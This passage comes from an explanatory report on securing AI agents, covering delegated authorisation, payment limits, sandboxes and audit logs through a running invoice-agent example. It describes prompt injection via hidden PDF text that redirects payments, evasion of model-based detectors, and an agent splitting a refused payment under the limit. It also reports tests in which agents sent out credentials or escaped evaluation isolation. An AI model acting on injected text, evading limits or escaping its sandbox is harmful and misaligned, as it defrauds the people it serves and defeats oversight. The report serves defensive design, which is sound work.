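    and the amount is at most 5,000 euros
```

The first two conditions use identity metadata. The service can look up this metadata in the identity record, or the authorisation server can copy it into the token. South expects that, in the near term, companies will treat agents much like existing service accounts and add claims for the model, its provider and its version. The metadata grants no permission by itself. An approved model version, for example, affects access only if someone has written a rule about it.

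Podala Narasimha gives a worked example for Kubernetes. One policy applies only to requests from accounts in the part of the cluster reserved for agents. It stops agents from deleting workloads or reducing a workload to zero running copies, although human operators may do both. The cluster's central server enforces the policy, so it still applies if an agent gets around the gateway with a stolen token. The platform assigns the accounts, so an agent can't escape the policy by describing itself as something else.

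The payment rule fails if the agent supplies its own attributes. Suppose the payment service reads the owner and model version from fields that the agent fills in. An agent with no owner and an unapproved model could enter the finance manager's name and a version from the approved list, and the rule would let it pay. Even an agent with no malicious intent could do this, because a language model might fill in a missing version with a plausible guess or follow an instruction hidden in an invoice to enter false details.

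Surapani and colleagues see a related problem with attributes such as the purpose of an action or the sensitivity of a document. If the software around the agent can't establish them reliably, the service must either refuse too many requests or rely on information from the model that the rule is supposed to control. For example, a rule that allows a payment only if its purpose is to pay a genuine invoice gives no protection if the model supplies the purpose.

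Each attribute should therefore come from a party that can know it and doesn't gain from a false answer. The company's staff directory can supply the owner, the provisioning service can supply the model version if it has checked that version, and the payment service can read the amount from the payment itself. Signing the token doesn't verify a self-declared version, just as signing a credential doesn't.

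True attributes can also go out of date. Surapani and colleagues mention an agent that a company approved to read a calendar, but which later gains access to email or payments. Nobody has changed its code, but the old approval now covers a much more powerful agent. They recommend a new approval whenever the agent gets another tool or a tool's description changes. A rule could help enforce this by comparing the agent's current tools with the list its owner approved.

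### What "payments.write" leaves out

Ana's token permits `payments.write`, but it doesn't include the supplier, amount, purpose or €5,000 limit. The payment service can enforce the limit only because the company has configured it there. If the agent used the same token at a service without that configuration, only the permissions on Ana's own account would restrict it.

The company could define narrower scopes, such as one for payments under €5,000. That would work for a few fixed categories, but limiting payments by both supplier and amount would require a separate scope for every combination.

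Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a parameter called `authorization_details`, which lets the client send a structured description of what it wants. Their own example happens to be a bank transfer. For the €6,200 invoice, the request could contain:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "6200.00" },
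  "creditorName": "Example Supplies",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the supplier's account)" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 0412"
}
```

The authorisation server can show Ana exactly this payment and ask for her consent. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that the server and the payment service then enforce that consent together. The payment service has to compare the transfer with the details Ana approved, and refuse it if the account number is different.

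This is a large improvement for payments, where banks already agree on what an amount and an account are. It is harder to use elsewhere because the client and the service need a common description of the action. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard gives a client no way to discover which fields a service expects, so their operators must agree on the fields separately. The draft would let services publish these descriptions and tell a client which details are missing. An agent that encounters a new service mid-task needs something like this, because there may be no developer available to read the documentation.

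Ana also has to choose how much each rich request covers. If each one describes a single payment, she has to approve every invoice and the agent saves her little work. If it describes a standing permission, such as payments up to €5,000 to existing suppliers, the service needs a type that can express those conditions. Either kind of request does little to establish a payment's purpose. For example, "Invoice 0412" identifies a document but doesn't establish that the company ordered the goods.

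### From Ana's instruction to a rule

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, try to connect a person's instruction with permissions that a service can check. (Tobin South later edited the OpenID Foundation's paper as well.) They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the necessary permission. Their framework uses three tokens:

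- The user's ID token contains information about Ana and is the same kind that ordinary website logins use.
- The agent-ID token contains the agent's identifier and can include its capabilities, limitations and relationships to other systems.
- The delegation token contains the permission. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and states the limits and the conditions under which it is valid.

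The delegation token may also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where the service can report what the agent does. The usual OAuth token contains less information about the agent, often little more than a client number. In one of the paper's examples, a medical portal could learn that an agent can't process video and send the recordings to a human instead. The user signs the delegation token, whereas the authorisation server signs an ordinary OAuth token. Ana's signature would be better evidence that she agreed than the server's, but she would need a signing key and software to manage it.

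South and colleagues distinguish limits on an agent's tasks from limits on the resources it can use. A task is something like "draft a financial report", and a resource is a file, a database or a tool. Resources are easier to control because a company can list them, and conventional software can enforce a rule about a folder without understanding what the agent is trying to do. South and colleagues therefore recommend resource rules as the foundation, with task instructions as additional guidance.

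A language model would help Ana write the rules. She might type "pay our regular suppliers, but nothing unusual", and the model would translate this into a supplier list and a maximum amount for her to correct and approve. The payment service would then enforce the written rule, regardless of how the agent interprets "unusual". A sub-agent from another company could also return its understanding of the limits as a structured rule, for Ana or the invoice agent to approve before work begins.

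South and colleagues leave tests of how reliably a model translates such instructions to future work, and they expect people to overlook some mistakes, especially in long policies. Ana would probably notice a limit of €50,000 but might miss one wrong supplier among three hundred. An attacker who can influence the model during the translation might also obtain a broader rule than she intended. South and colleagues suggest keeping this step separate from ordinary conversations with the agent, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The rule will also become outdated as suppliers and staff change.

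Users may also have to sign in separately for each service the agent uses, and the OpenID provider could track the agent's activity across all of them. Verifiable credentials, a format for signed claims that doesn't depend on one provider, would improve privacy, but developers would have to rebuild functions such as renewal and revocation that OAuth systems already have.

For the invoice agent, a rich authorisation request combined with the company's own payment rules is probably enough, since amounts and account numbers are easy to specify. The framework of South and colleagues is more useful for an assistant with an open-ended job, but the translation is also hardest to check in that case. Surapani and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to connect an instruction in ordinary language to the agent's intermediate decisions and its final action.

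## Why can a correctly identified agent still do what nobody authorised?

The confused deputy problem gets its name from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells it as a "nearly true story". Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

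The compiler had that permission only to record statistics. According to Hardy, the problem was that it ran with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Better authentication wouldn't have helped, because nobody had impersonated the compiler.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to the system directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then a programmer would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a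 capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the output file, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write there.

### A new bank account in a valid request

The invoice agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds Ana's authority to pay suppliers, and it reads documents from people who have no authority over the company's money. Suppose an attacker emails an invoice for €4,200 in the name of an existing supplier. In small white text in the PDF, the attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks and tells the agent to pay a new account. The agent then requests a payment to that account.

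The payment service checks the credential, which belongs to the invoice agent. The token is genuine and permits payments. The supplier is on the list, and the amount is below €5,000. Each of these checks gives the right answer, but the money still goes to the attacker. Ana authorised payments to suppliers, but not to this account.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts instructions in material that the agent will read later. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way to bypass authorisation. The agent has permission to read the invoice but not to take instructions from it, and a language model cannot reliably do the first without the second. In their view, the damage depends more on how much authority the agent holds when it reads the text than on how clever the text is.

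They also give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent pays with a valid credential. Attenuation would have prevented that payment, since a summary doesn't require permission to pay. It doesn't prevent the €4,200 payment, because paying invoices is the invoice agent's job. The PDF sub-agent can't make payments, but that doesn't prevent the €4,200 payment either, because its task is to return an account number and it returns the attacker's.

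The attacker may not need the hidden text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indirect prompt injection from malicious data injection, in which the attacker supplies false values without any instructions. For example, the attacker could send an invoice with the wrong account number in the usual place. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not catch this fraud, which also works on human clerks.

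Filters can catch some hidden instructions, but Kim and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to a model-based detector often get past it. Surapani and colleagues say that a failure rate of a few per cent is too high for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. If each malicious invoice had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have about an 87% chance of at least one payment.

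### The model proposes, and something else decides

The model only proposes a payment, so Surapani and colleagues want an enforcement point outside the model to decide whether the payment goes through. A system prompt rule such as "never pay a new account" doesn't count as one, because the same model that reads the invoice has to follow the rule.

Developers can train a model to give its operator's instructions priority over text in documents. Surapani and colleagues welcome this as a first filter because it reduces bad proposals. But the model still complies only most of the time, nobody can verify its behaviour for every input, and it produces no record of a policy decision. They also mention reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure used in training while defeating its purpose. A company shouldn't assume that such a model's goals match what its user authorised.

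An enforcement point needs facts about the request to make a better decision than the model. For the €4,200 payment, they would be:

| Fact | In the fraudulent request | Is it a reason to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | No |
| Agent, and any agent that called it | The invoice agent | No |
| Operation | Make a payment | No |
| Arguments | €4,200, an existing supplier, a new account number | Yes, if the service compares the account with the one on file |
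| Scope of the delegation | Existing suppliers, up to €5,000 | Only if the scope also covers accounts |
| Time and state of the task | The token is valid and the task is open | No |
| Source of the content behind the request | The account number came from an emailed PDF | Yes, if the company has a rule about such sources |

The account number and where it came from are the useful evidence for deciding whether to refuse the request. The identity record helps identify the user and the agent, but neither is a reason to refuse.

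Surapani and colleagues therefore want the enforcement point to track the path of the information as well as the delegation. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then send an email. The enforcement point refuses both calls without having to recognise the text as an attack, because the user delegated only calendar access and the requests derive from an untrusted invitation.

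The invoice agent is harder to protect because the attacker wants it to do its normal job with one argument changed. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation before it sends, writes or pays anything. The invoice agent reads an outsider's document before each payment, so every payment would need fresh authorisation. Tracking individual values would be more practical. For example, the company could let an invoice determine the amount, up to the limit, but never the account.

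CaMeL, a research system that Surapani and colleagues discuss, derives the agent's plan only from the user's request, so text in a document can't add steps to it. This would stop an invoice from making the agent change a password. But if the plan is to pay whichever account appears on the invoice, an attacker could redirect the payment without changing the plan, so the company would still need a rule about which accounts the agent may pay.

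### Checking the account number

The simplest such rule is for the payment service to compare the account number with the one in the company's supplier records. In a stricter version, based on Hardy's idea, the agent would submit only a supplier reference and an amount, and the service would look up the account itself. No text in an invoice could then make the agent pay a new account, because the agent would have no way to specify one. An attacker might still get the agent to pay the wrong supplier, and the company would have to protect the process for changing a supplier's account. Surapani and colleagues found no framework that applies the capability approach all the way from the user to the tools.

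*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, runs a fixed series of checks on each request, including a maximum amount, permitted hours, a list of permitted recipient addresses and a minimum balance. The list would catch the attacker's account. The protocol can also require a review of a first payment, but this means the agent's first successful payment under a policy, not its first payment to a particular recipient, so a company couldn't rely on the review to catch new accounts.

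A policy check also has to use the same values as the payment. If the agent sends a separate summary for the check along with the payment order, the two might differ. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that avoids this by taking the values only from the authenticated checkout, which is the signed description of the purchase. The service rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with a separate claim that the amount is $1.

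The company also has to decide where to put the enforcement point. A guard in the agent's own software may be able to trace the account number back to the PDF, but a sub-agent that calls the payment service directly would bypass it. The payment service can refuse a call that arrives by any route, but it usually receives only the token and the payment details. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single location provides both the history of the task and control over the final action, so they recommend several enforcement points. For the invoice agent, a check at the payment service would probably provide most of the protection, because it needs only the supplier records and not the task history.

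### The aiAuthZ experiments

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an enforcement point built as a gateway on a separate machine and tested in several experiments. The agent can neither read nor change the gateway's policy. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and each tool call must refer to the latest message the gateway has verified, so the gateway can connect the call to the person who wrote that message. It then checks the person's role, the call's arguments and how often the workspace has used the tool.

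The experiment closest to the invoice example used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads during ordinary work. Kodathala tested two models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 20 combinations of a task and an attack. Each model ran with no defence, with the gateway, and with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it.

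The gateway's main rule was a list of known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments, changes to scheduled transactions and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, so the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models. A 20-point fall from one blocked payment suggests that there were only about five such tasks.

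The seven blocked calls are weak evidence for the gateway, because no attack succeeded against either model even without a defence. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway could do more harm than good on these tasks. Spotlighting did worse on Gemini 3 Flash, where two of the 20 attacks succeeded, although the sample is small.

Checking the user's identity didn't contribute to these results. The malicious text took effect under the user's own authority, just as the false invoice takes effect under Ana's. Kodathala attributes the blocking to the payee list and says that any policy layer with the same list would have blocked the same calls. (A payee list doesn't explain the two password changes, so another rule presumably stopped those.)

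Identity matters more when the attacker is someone other than the user. Kodathala tested this with nine case studies from *Agents of Chaos*, a project in which 20 researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks and documented what went wrong. His gateway blocked the attack in all nine cases, a policy that checked only arguments blocked four, and a design based on delegation tokens blocked none.

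The argument-only policy missed five cases in which somebody claimed an authority they didn't have and asked for a tool that the agent's owner could legitimately use. A policy that ignores the sender has to allow the tool for everybody or nobody. If a colleague wrote "Ana here, please pay this" in a chat that the invoice agent reads, Kodathala's gateway would attribute the request to the colleague and apply the colleague's permissions.

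The scores aren't a ranking of the rival products, because Kodathala wrote simplified versions of both designs himself. He explains that a delegation protocol is meant to work with a separate policy engine. The score of zero shows how delegation tokens perform without that engine, which would normally do the blocking.

In another experiment, Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala recognises that this was almost guaranteed, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and he registered the caller as a non-owner. The variation between models is more informative because it suggests that a company can't get reliable refusals simply by paying for a better model.

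Kodathala tested his own system on only a few cases, and he didn't compare it with defences such as CaMeL that run within the agent's software. The gateway also works only if the agent has to use it. When he left on the built-in shell, file and web tools of two agent runtimes, the model used those tools and never called the gateway.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a larger test of a similar system, also run by the system's developer. Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty for successful attacks on an agent and recorded 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. Attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. A policy that forbids all payments would also achieve zero, so the figure needs to be read alongside the share of legitimate requests that get through. Surapani and colleagues complain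 that studies almost always leave out that share.

*APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up to Uchibeke's paper, covers 14 models from eight labs. It varies the enforcement design, uses attacks that people wrote for a bounty, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes something. This isolates the effect of enforcement better, but the study isn't independent. It cites a separate group that reached a compatible conclusion about agent payments by analysing a design rather than testing one. An independent test of comparable enforcement still seems to be missing.

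### Twenty payments of €4,900

An enforcement point can check every payment correctly and still let too much money leave the company. Suppose the invoice agent makes twenty payments of €4,900 to existing suppliers in one month. Each is below the €5,000 limit, but together they come to €98,000, which would have needed Ana's approval as a single payment.

This could happen without an attacker. A model trained to finish its tasks might have split the €6,200 invoice into two payments of €3,100 after the payment service refused it.

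The service does not detect the problem because it checks each request against the rule separately and keeps no running total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes how a series of valid transactions can exceed the intended budget through repetition, splitting or timing. Several colluding agents can also spread the payments across their identities. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, considers this typical of attacks on agents, where individually harmless, authorised actions can combine to cause harm.

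Surapani and colleagues rate aggregation as the least satisfied of their seven requirements for agent authorisation. They are mainly concerned with information. For example, an assistant that may read a user's calendar, location and email could work out a relationship that none of the three reveals on its own. It is hard to limit what an agent can infer, but a company can at least add up payments.

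*Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a protocol and describes an agent that may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. If the payment service enforced the same limits in euros, it would allow five payments of €4,900 and refuse the sixth, so the company would lose €24,500 instead of €98,000.

To apply a monthly limit, the service has to identify which payments to add together. An identifier for a single run of the agent wouldn't work, because the total would restart from zero with each run, and twenty runs could make one payment each. A longer-lasting identifier for the agent would solve that, but Ana might use two agents, each with its own €25,000 limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two others, each of which may buy one item. Each of the two stays within its limit, but together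 they buy two items.

The total should therefore be attached to the authority the agents share, here Ana's delegation. That delegation needs a stable identifier, which every agent must include in each payment request. The links between parent agents and sub-agents in their identity records could help the service check that it has grouped the requests correctly. An agent also mustn't be able to get a fresh allowance by registering under a new name.

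The company could instead divide the budget in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, a parent agent that hands work to a sub-agent also hands over part of its allowance, and the framework subtracts that amount from the parent's total. An early version let a parent increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative amount, but the developers have since fixed this.

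When agents share a spending limit, the service must check the remaining amount and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Suppose the invoice agent has spent €19,600 of its €25,000 limit, and two sub-agents with permission to pay each request €4,900 at the same moment. If the service checks both requests before it records either payment, it finds €5,400 available each time and allows both, which brings the total to €29,400.

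An agent may also submit a payment twice if the connection fails after the bank has sent the money but before the agent receives confirmation. Each payment therefore needs its own number, which stays the same for every attempt. Without it, the service could pay the invoice twice or count one payment twice.

The service also can't release reserved money as soon as the company withdraws the agent's permission, because a payment may already be under way. TrustBound gives the example of an agent that has claimed a $300 allowance for a $500 trip. If the operator retires the allowance, the agent can no longer use it, but the $300 stays reserved in case the agent has already spent it.

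Even a well-designed limit can block genuine payments as well as theft. If the company really owes twenty suppliers €4,900 each, the service will still refuse the sixth invoice. The company can raise the limit and accept a larger possible loss, or ask Ana to approve the remaining fifteen.

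## What does a sandbox do that identity cannot?

The payment service can enforce its limits only on requests that reach it. Suppose a malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the PDF reader to start a program that collects passwords and sends them to a stranger's server. That program never contacts the payment service. It may also run under the sub-agent's name and with its credential, so it would pass an identity check. A sandbox can stop the program because the sandbox's limits apply to everything inside it, whatever name the program runs under.

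Even a genuine user can pass on a harmful request. InfoQ (2026) reports a controlled test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in which testers deceived an employee into asking a coding agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Both identities were genuine, so only a limit on file access or outbound connections could have reliably stopped the transfer.

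### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A program asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it wants to open a file or a network connection. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent can reach. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts them by where the boundary lies: in the shared kernel, in the runtime of a programming language, or between separate kernels. In practice, a company would probably choose from four options:

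- A process sandbox uses features of the operating system to restrict a program to certain folders and connections. The program still shares the host's kernel.
- A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. It also shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program out.
- gVisor adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel. This layer handles most of the program's requests itself, so malicious code would have to defeat it before attacking the real kernel.
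- A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps to separate it from the host. Its security depends on the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its hardware.

Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the isolation of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly, and says the strength of a container's isolation depends on its setup. Stronger isolation can slow programs down. According to the guide, gVisor barely slows pure computation, but a program that constantly opens and closes files may run up to 200 times slower.

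gVisor's delay would barely slow the invoice agent, which spends most of its time waiting for its language model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model to respond. Virtual machines can also start quickly. Anthropic's guide gives a figure of under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, a stripped-down type, so the company could start a new one for every PDF without much delay.

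All of these barriers have to cover every way the agent can affect something outside. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system that runs tools inside a language runtime when the agent calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server. The MCP calls need their own protection.

### Which addresses the invoice agent can reach

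The company wants the invoice agent to reach only the mailbox, the payment service and the language model it runs on. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all traffic in both directions and then adding the permitted destinations. The rules should list outside services by host name, because their IP addresses change.

The filter should run outside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent can't switch it off. In one setup in Anthropic's guide, the container has no network connection of its own, only a link to a proxy on the host that checks each destination against the list. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a similar design using a virtual machine with no network card. If the agent requests an address that isn't on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

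With either design, the program from the malicious PDF could collect passwords but couldn't send them to the stranger's server. A valid credential wouldn't help, because the proxy checks the destination.

However, a list of permitted destinations doesn't control what the agent does at each one. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the network filter restricts the domains a program can contact but doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic. If the invoice agent can send email as well as read it, an attacker could have it send the supplier list to anyone through the permitted mail server. The company can prevent this through authorisation, by giving the agent read-only permission for the mailbox.

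Data can also leave the sandbox through the language model. Podala Narasimha points out that the model's address has to be on the allowlist and that the provider receives whatever the agent puts in its prompts. The company can limit what the agent reads, but it can't block the connection without stopping the agent.

### A harmful payment never leaves the sandbox

The fraudulent €4,200 payment to the attacker's account also uses a permitted connection, and no program escapes the sandbox. Moving the agent from a container to a virtual machine would not stop the payment.

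A sandbox can't tell a good payment from a bad one unless somebody gives it the company's payment rules, and it would then be doing the job of authorisation. The designers of two recent sandboxes acknowledge this limit. Ghosh writes that Tracekit Box decides who the agent may talk to, "not what it says". *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely, but deliberately excludes the misuse of authorised remote services from its guarantees.

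The payment service therefore has to check the account number itself and stop the transfer. The sandbox can prevent the agent from bypassing that check by reaching a bank's website another way.

### Where the sandbox and the identity layer meet

The invoice agent needs the mailbox and the payment service, but its PDF sub-agent should reach neither, so the platform has to tell them apart before it can apply the right limits to each. In Podala Narasimha's examples for Kubernetes, a network rule selects programs by a label, and a rule about changes to the cluster selects them by service account, the identity that Kubernetes gives to a program. If somebody put the invoice agent's label on the PDF sub-agent, the network rule would let the sub-agent, which reads strangers' files, reach the payment service.

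An agent that can edit its own label or account could widen its own limits, so Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to control the link between a service account and its cloud permissions. Abdollahi and colleagues identify a virtual machine by a hash of the software it starts with, which is harder to change than a label. The firmware connects the virtual machine only to a supervising machine with the expected hash.

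Sandboxes also give the company a safe place to keep credentials. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model have no access to them, but a program the model starts could still search the agent's files for a key. Kim and colleagues note that the instructions for many agent frameworks have developers store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which such a program may be able to read.

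Anthropic's guide recommends keeping the credential in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy adds it before forwarding the request. In the designs by Ghosh and by Abdollahi and colleagues, the agent holds a fake credential that would be useless to a thief who copied everything in the sandbox. A component outside the sandbox replaces it with the real one only in requests to approved destinations.

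A proxy can't add a credential to an encrypted request unless it decrypts the request first, so the agent has to trust the proxy's certificate. The alternative is a separate tool outside the sandbox that makes the authenticated request for the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues also warn that a service might accidentally repeat the real credential in its response.

More importantly, the agent can still use a credential that it can't read. The proxy would add the real token to the fraudulent €4,200 request, just as it would to any other. The proxy also has to identify which agent sent a request before it chooses a token. If it adds Ana's token to every request from the sandbox, the payment service can tell only that some program in the sandbox requested a payment.

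In the third connection, information passes the other way, from the sandbox to the identity layer. A provisioning service may check an agent's environment before it issues a credential, and the sandbox can supply some of the evidence. In Airlock, the firmware produces a statement that covers the supervising machine's software, the identity of the agent's virtual machine and the restrictions on its communication. A provisioning service could require this statement before it gives the invoice agent a credential for payments.

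Abdollahi and colleagues caution that such a statement doesn't prove that the agent is honest or that nobody has compromised the software since it started. Their system is still a prototype. They couldn't buy a processor with the necessary features, so they measured performance on a board that imitates those features in software. File access and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but the network's capacity fell by at least half.

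### Two agents with one service account

Suppose the company adds a second agent, which answers suppliers' questions by email. To save work, an administrator runs it in the same container as the invoice agent and under the same service account. The new agent needs the mailbox but doesn't need to make payments.

Since the network rules apply to the whole container, the reply agent can now reach the payment service and obtain the same credential as the invoice agent. An attacker who takes control of the reply agent through an email could request a payment, and the request would be valid and come from an account that often makes payments. The service's rules might still catch a wrong account number, but the service couldn't refuse the request on the ground that the reply agent shouldn't make payments.

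The administrator might try to fix this by giving the two agents different service accounts while leaving them in one container. The payment service would then receive two names, but if both credentials are in files that either program can read, the reply agent can present the invoice agent's credential. The names are reliable only if something stops each agent from reading the other's credential.

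Running the agents in separate containers with one service account would also leave a gap. The company could prevent this attack by blocking the reply agent's route to the payment service. But the two agents would still look the same and have the same permissions at any service both may use, such as the mailbox.

| | One service account | Two service accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One container | Both agents can reach the payment service, which can't tell them apart | The service receives two names, but either agent may be able to use the other's credential |
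| Two containers | The network limits can differ, but a service that both agents use can't tell them apart | The limits and permissions can differ, and each credential stays with its agent |

Podala Narasimha recommends a separate service account for every agent. Programs that run code written by a model should get no token for the cluster, and each session should have a new sandbox. If several users shared one sandbox, material from one session could affect the next.

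The same choice arises within a single agent. Airlock puts an agent in one virtual machine with its tools and sub-agents, so the outer boundary wouldn't separate the invoice agent from its PDF reader. To separate them, the company would have to run the reader in another virtual machine. Kim and colleagues warn that separation makes agents less useful because their parts can share less, and they say that how to divide an agent well is an open problem.

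### Two penetration tests

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when developers rely on weak isolation. A team from IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products in 2025. Earlier research had concentrated on open-source agents, and they wanted to know whether commercial development and security reviews produced safer ones.

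The first product reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs to the code. The testers worked on a copy of the product in an isolated environment and could read its source code, although they say a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. They considered two attackers: a repository's owner, and an outsider who could only read the repository's code and write bug reports. The second product lets customers build chatbots with tools, and the attacker they considered was an ordinary customer.

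The testers managed to run their own commands on the hosting platform of both products. What they could do next depended on the isolation, which was poor:

- Both products gave the agent's code excessive privileges and allowed it to connect to outside addresses.
- The first product's container had access to internal storage with copies of other repositories.
- The second product's container held certificates and the addresses of internal services.
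- Files in the second product could survive from one session to the next, so one customer might see another's data.

The developers of the first product assumed their existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring didn't flag the malicious activity because the activity came from a trusted internal service. Better authentication wouldn't have solved this, because the activity really did come from that service. The monitoring needed to check what the service was doing.

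Eykholt and colleagues tested only two products, which they don't name, so their results can't show how common these weaknesses are. They recommend stricter containers, a short list of outbound addresses and detailed access rules, but they didn't report testing again with those measures in place. They also reviewed the design of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as of February 2026. OpenClaw can run tools in containers, but by default its main session runs outside a sandbox, and the assistant typically has all the privileges of the user who started it. This suggests that the problem persisted into 2026, but it doesn't show whether the two tested products improved.

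### What the Kubernetes framework adds, and who has tested it

Podala Narasimha's framework includes most of the missing controls. Model-written code runs in gVisor or in small virtual machines, with no route to the internet. The agent itself can contact only the gateway, its model and the DNS service, so it has no direct connection to the cluster's central server. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make any changes. A monitoring tool stops any sandboxed program that tries to open a credential file it does not need.

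The framework is also meant to avoid a dangerous combination within one session: untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and the ability to communicate with outsiders or change something. The invoice agent's job involves all three, since it reads strangers' emails, has authority over the company's money and sends payments. The sandbox can block every other way of contacting outsiders, but not the payments. Podala Narasimha would require human approval for such a combination.

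The framework's table of threats lists isolation as a primary control against malicious code that tries to escape, and network limits as a primary control against data theft. It lists neither as a control against confused deputies or untraceable actions, the two threats that identity mainly covers. It also lists none of the three as a control against an agent that misuses a permitted tool.

These entries are the author's assessment, and the paper's four attack scenarios are imagined. The paper proposes several experiments, including one that would switch off the upper layers and check whether a lower one still prevents the harm. That test would be particularly useful because the framework depends on its layers failing independently.

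Tracekit Box passed all 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks on a real machine. The checks confirmed, for example, that the virtual machine had no network interface and that the proxy inserted a secret only where it should. But Ghosh both built the system and chose the checks. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard for buyers to judge how far to trust them.

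In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached an outside company's systems from an environment meant to isolate them, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August. Isolation therefore needs independent checks. For the invoice agent, someone who didn't build the sandbox could run a harmless test program inside it, confirm that the program can reach only the permitted addresses, and repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

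## What must a log record so that an action can be traced?

In November, a bookkeeper asks one of the company's suppliers about the €4,200 payment the invoice agent made on 7 October. The supplier replies that it never sent that invoice or received the money. By then the access token has expired, the sandbox no longer exists and the bank can't recall the payment. The company has to use its logs to find out which program requested the payment, for whom, and why the payment service allowed it.

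Kasselman and colleagues treat logging as a security control as well as a help in running the system. Their draft requires a durable record of authorisation decisions, in which every entry contains at least:

- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system that delegated authority to it, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision
- the time, and a number that links entries about the same request or transaction
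- the results of any environment check, or other risk information, that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other countermeasure, and its cause

### Two entries for one payment

Suppose the invoice agent pays through an account that all the company's finance software shares. The payment service's log might contain this line:

```
2026-10-07T09:14:22Z  finance-service  POST /payments  allowed
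```

With the draft's fields, the entry for the same payment could be:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z",
  "request": "r-88c1",
  "agent": "invoice-agent-7f3a",
  "on_behalf_of": "ana",
  "resource": "payment-service",
  "action": "pay EUR 4200.00, supplier 118, account ending 0931",
  "decision": "allowed: existing supplier, at most 5000",
  "risk_state": "environment check passed at 08:55",
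  "revocation": "none",
  "token_id": "t-19"
}
```

The token identifier helps connect this entry with others, though it isn't part of the minimum. If the company later withdrew the agent's permission, the withdrawal would get its own entry.

| The investigator's question | Shared account | Entry with the draft's fields |
|---|---|---|
| When did the service allow the payment? | 09:14 | 09:14 |
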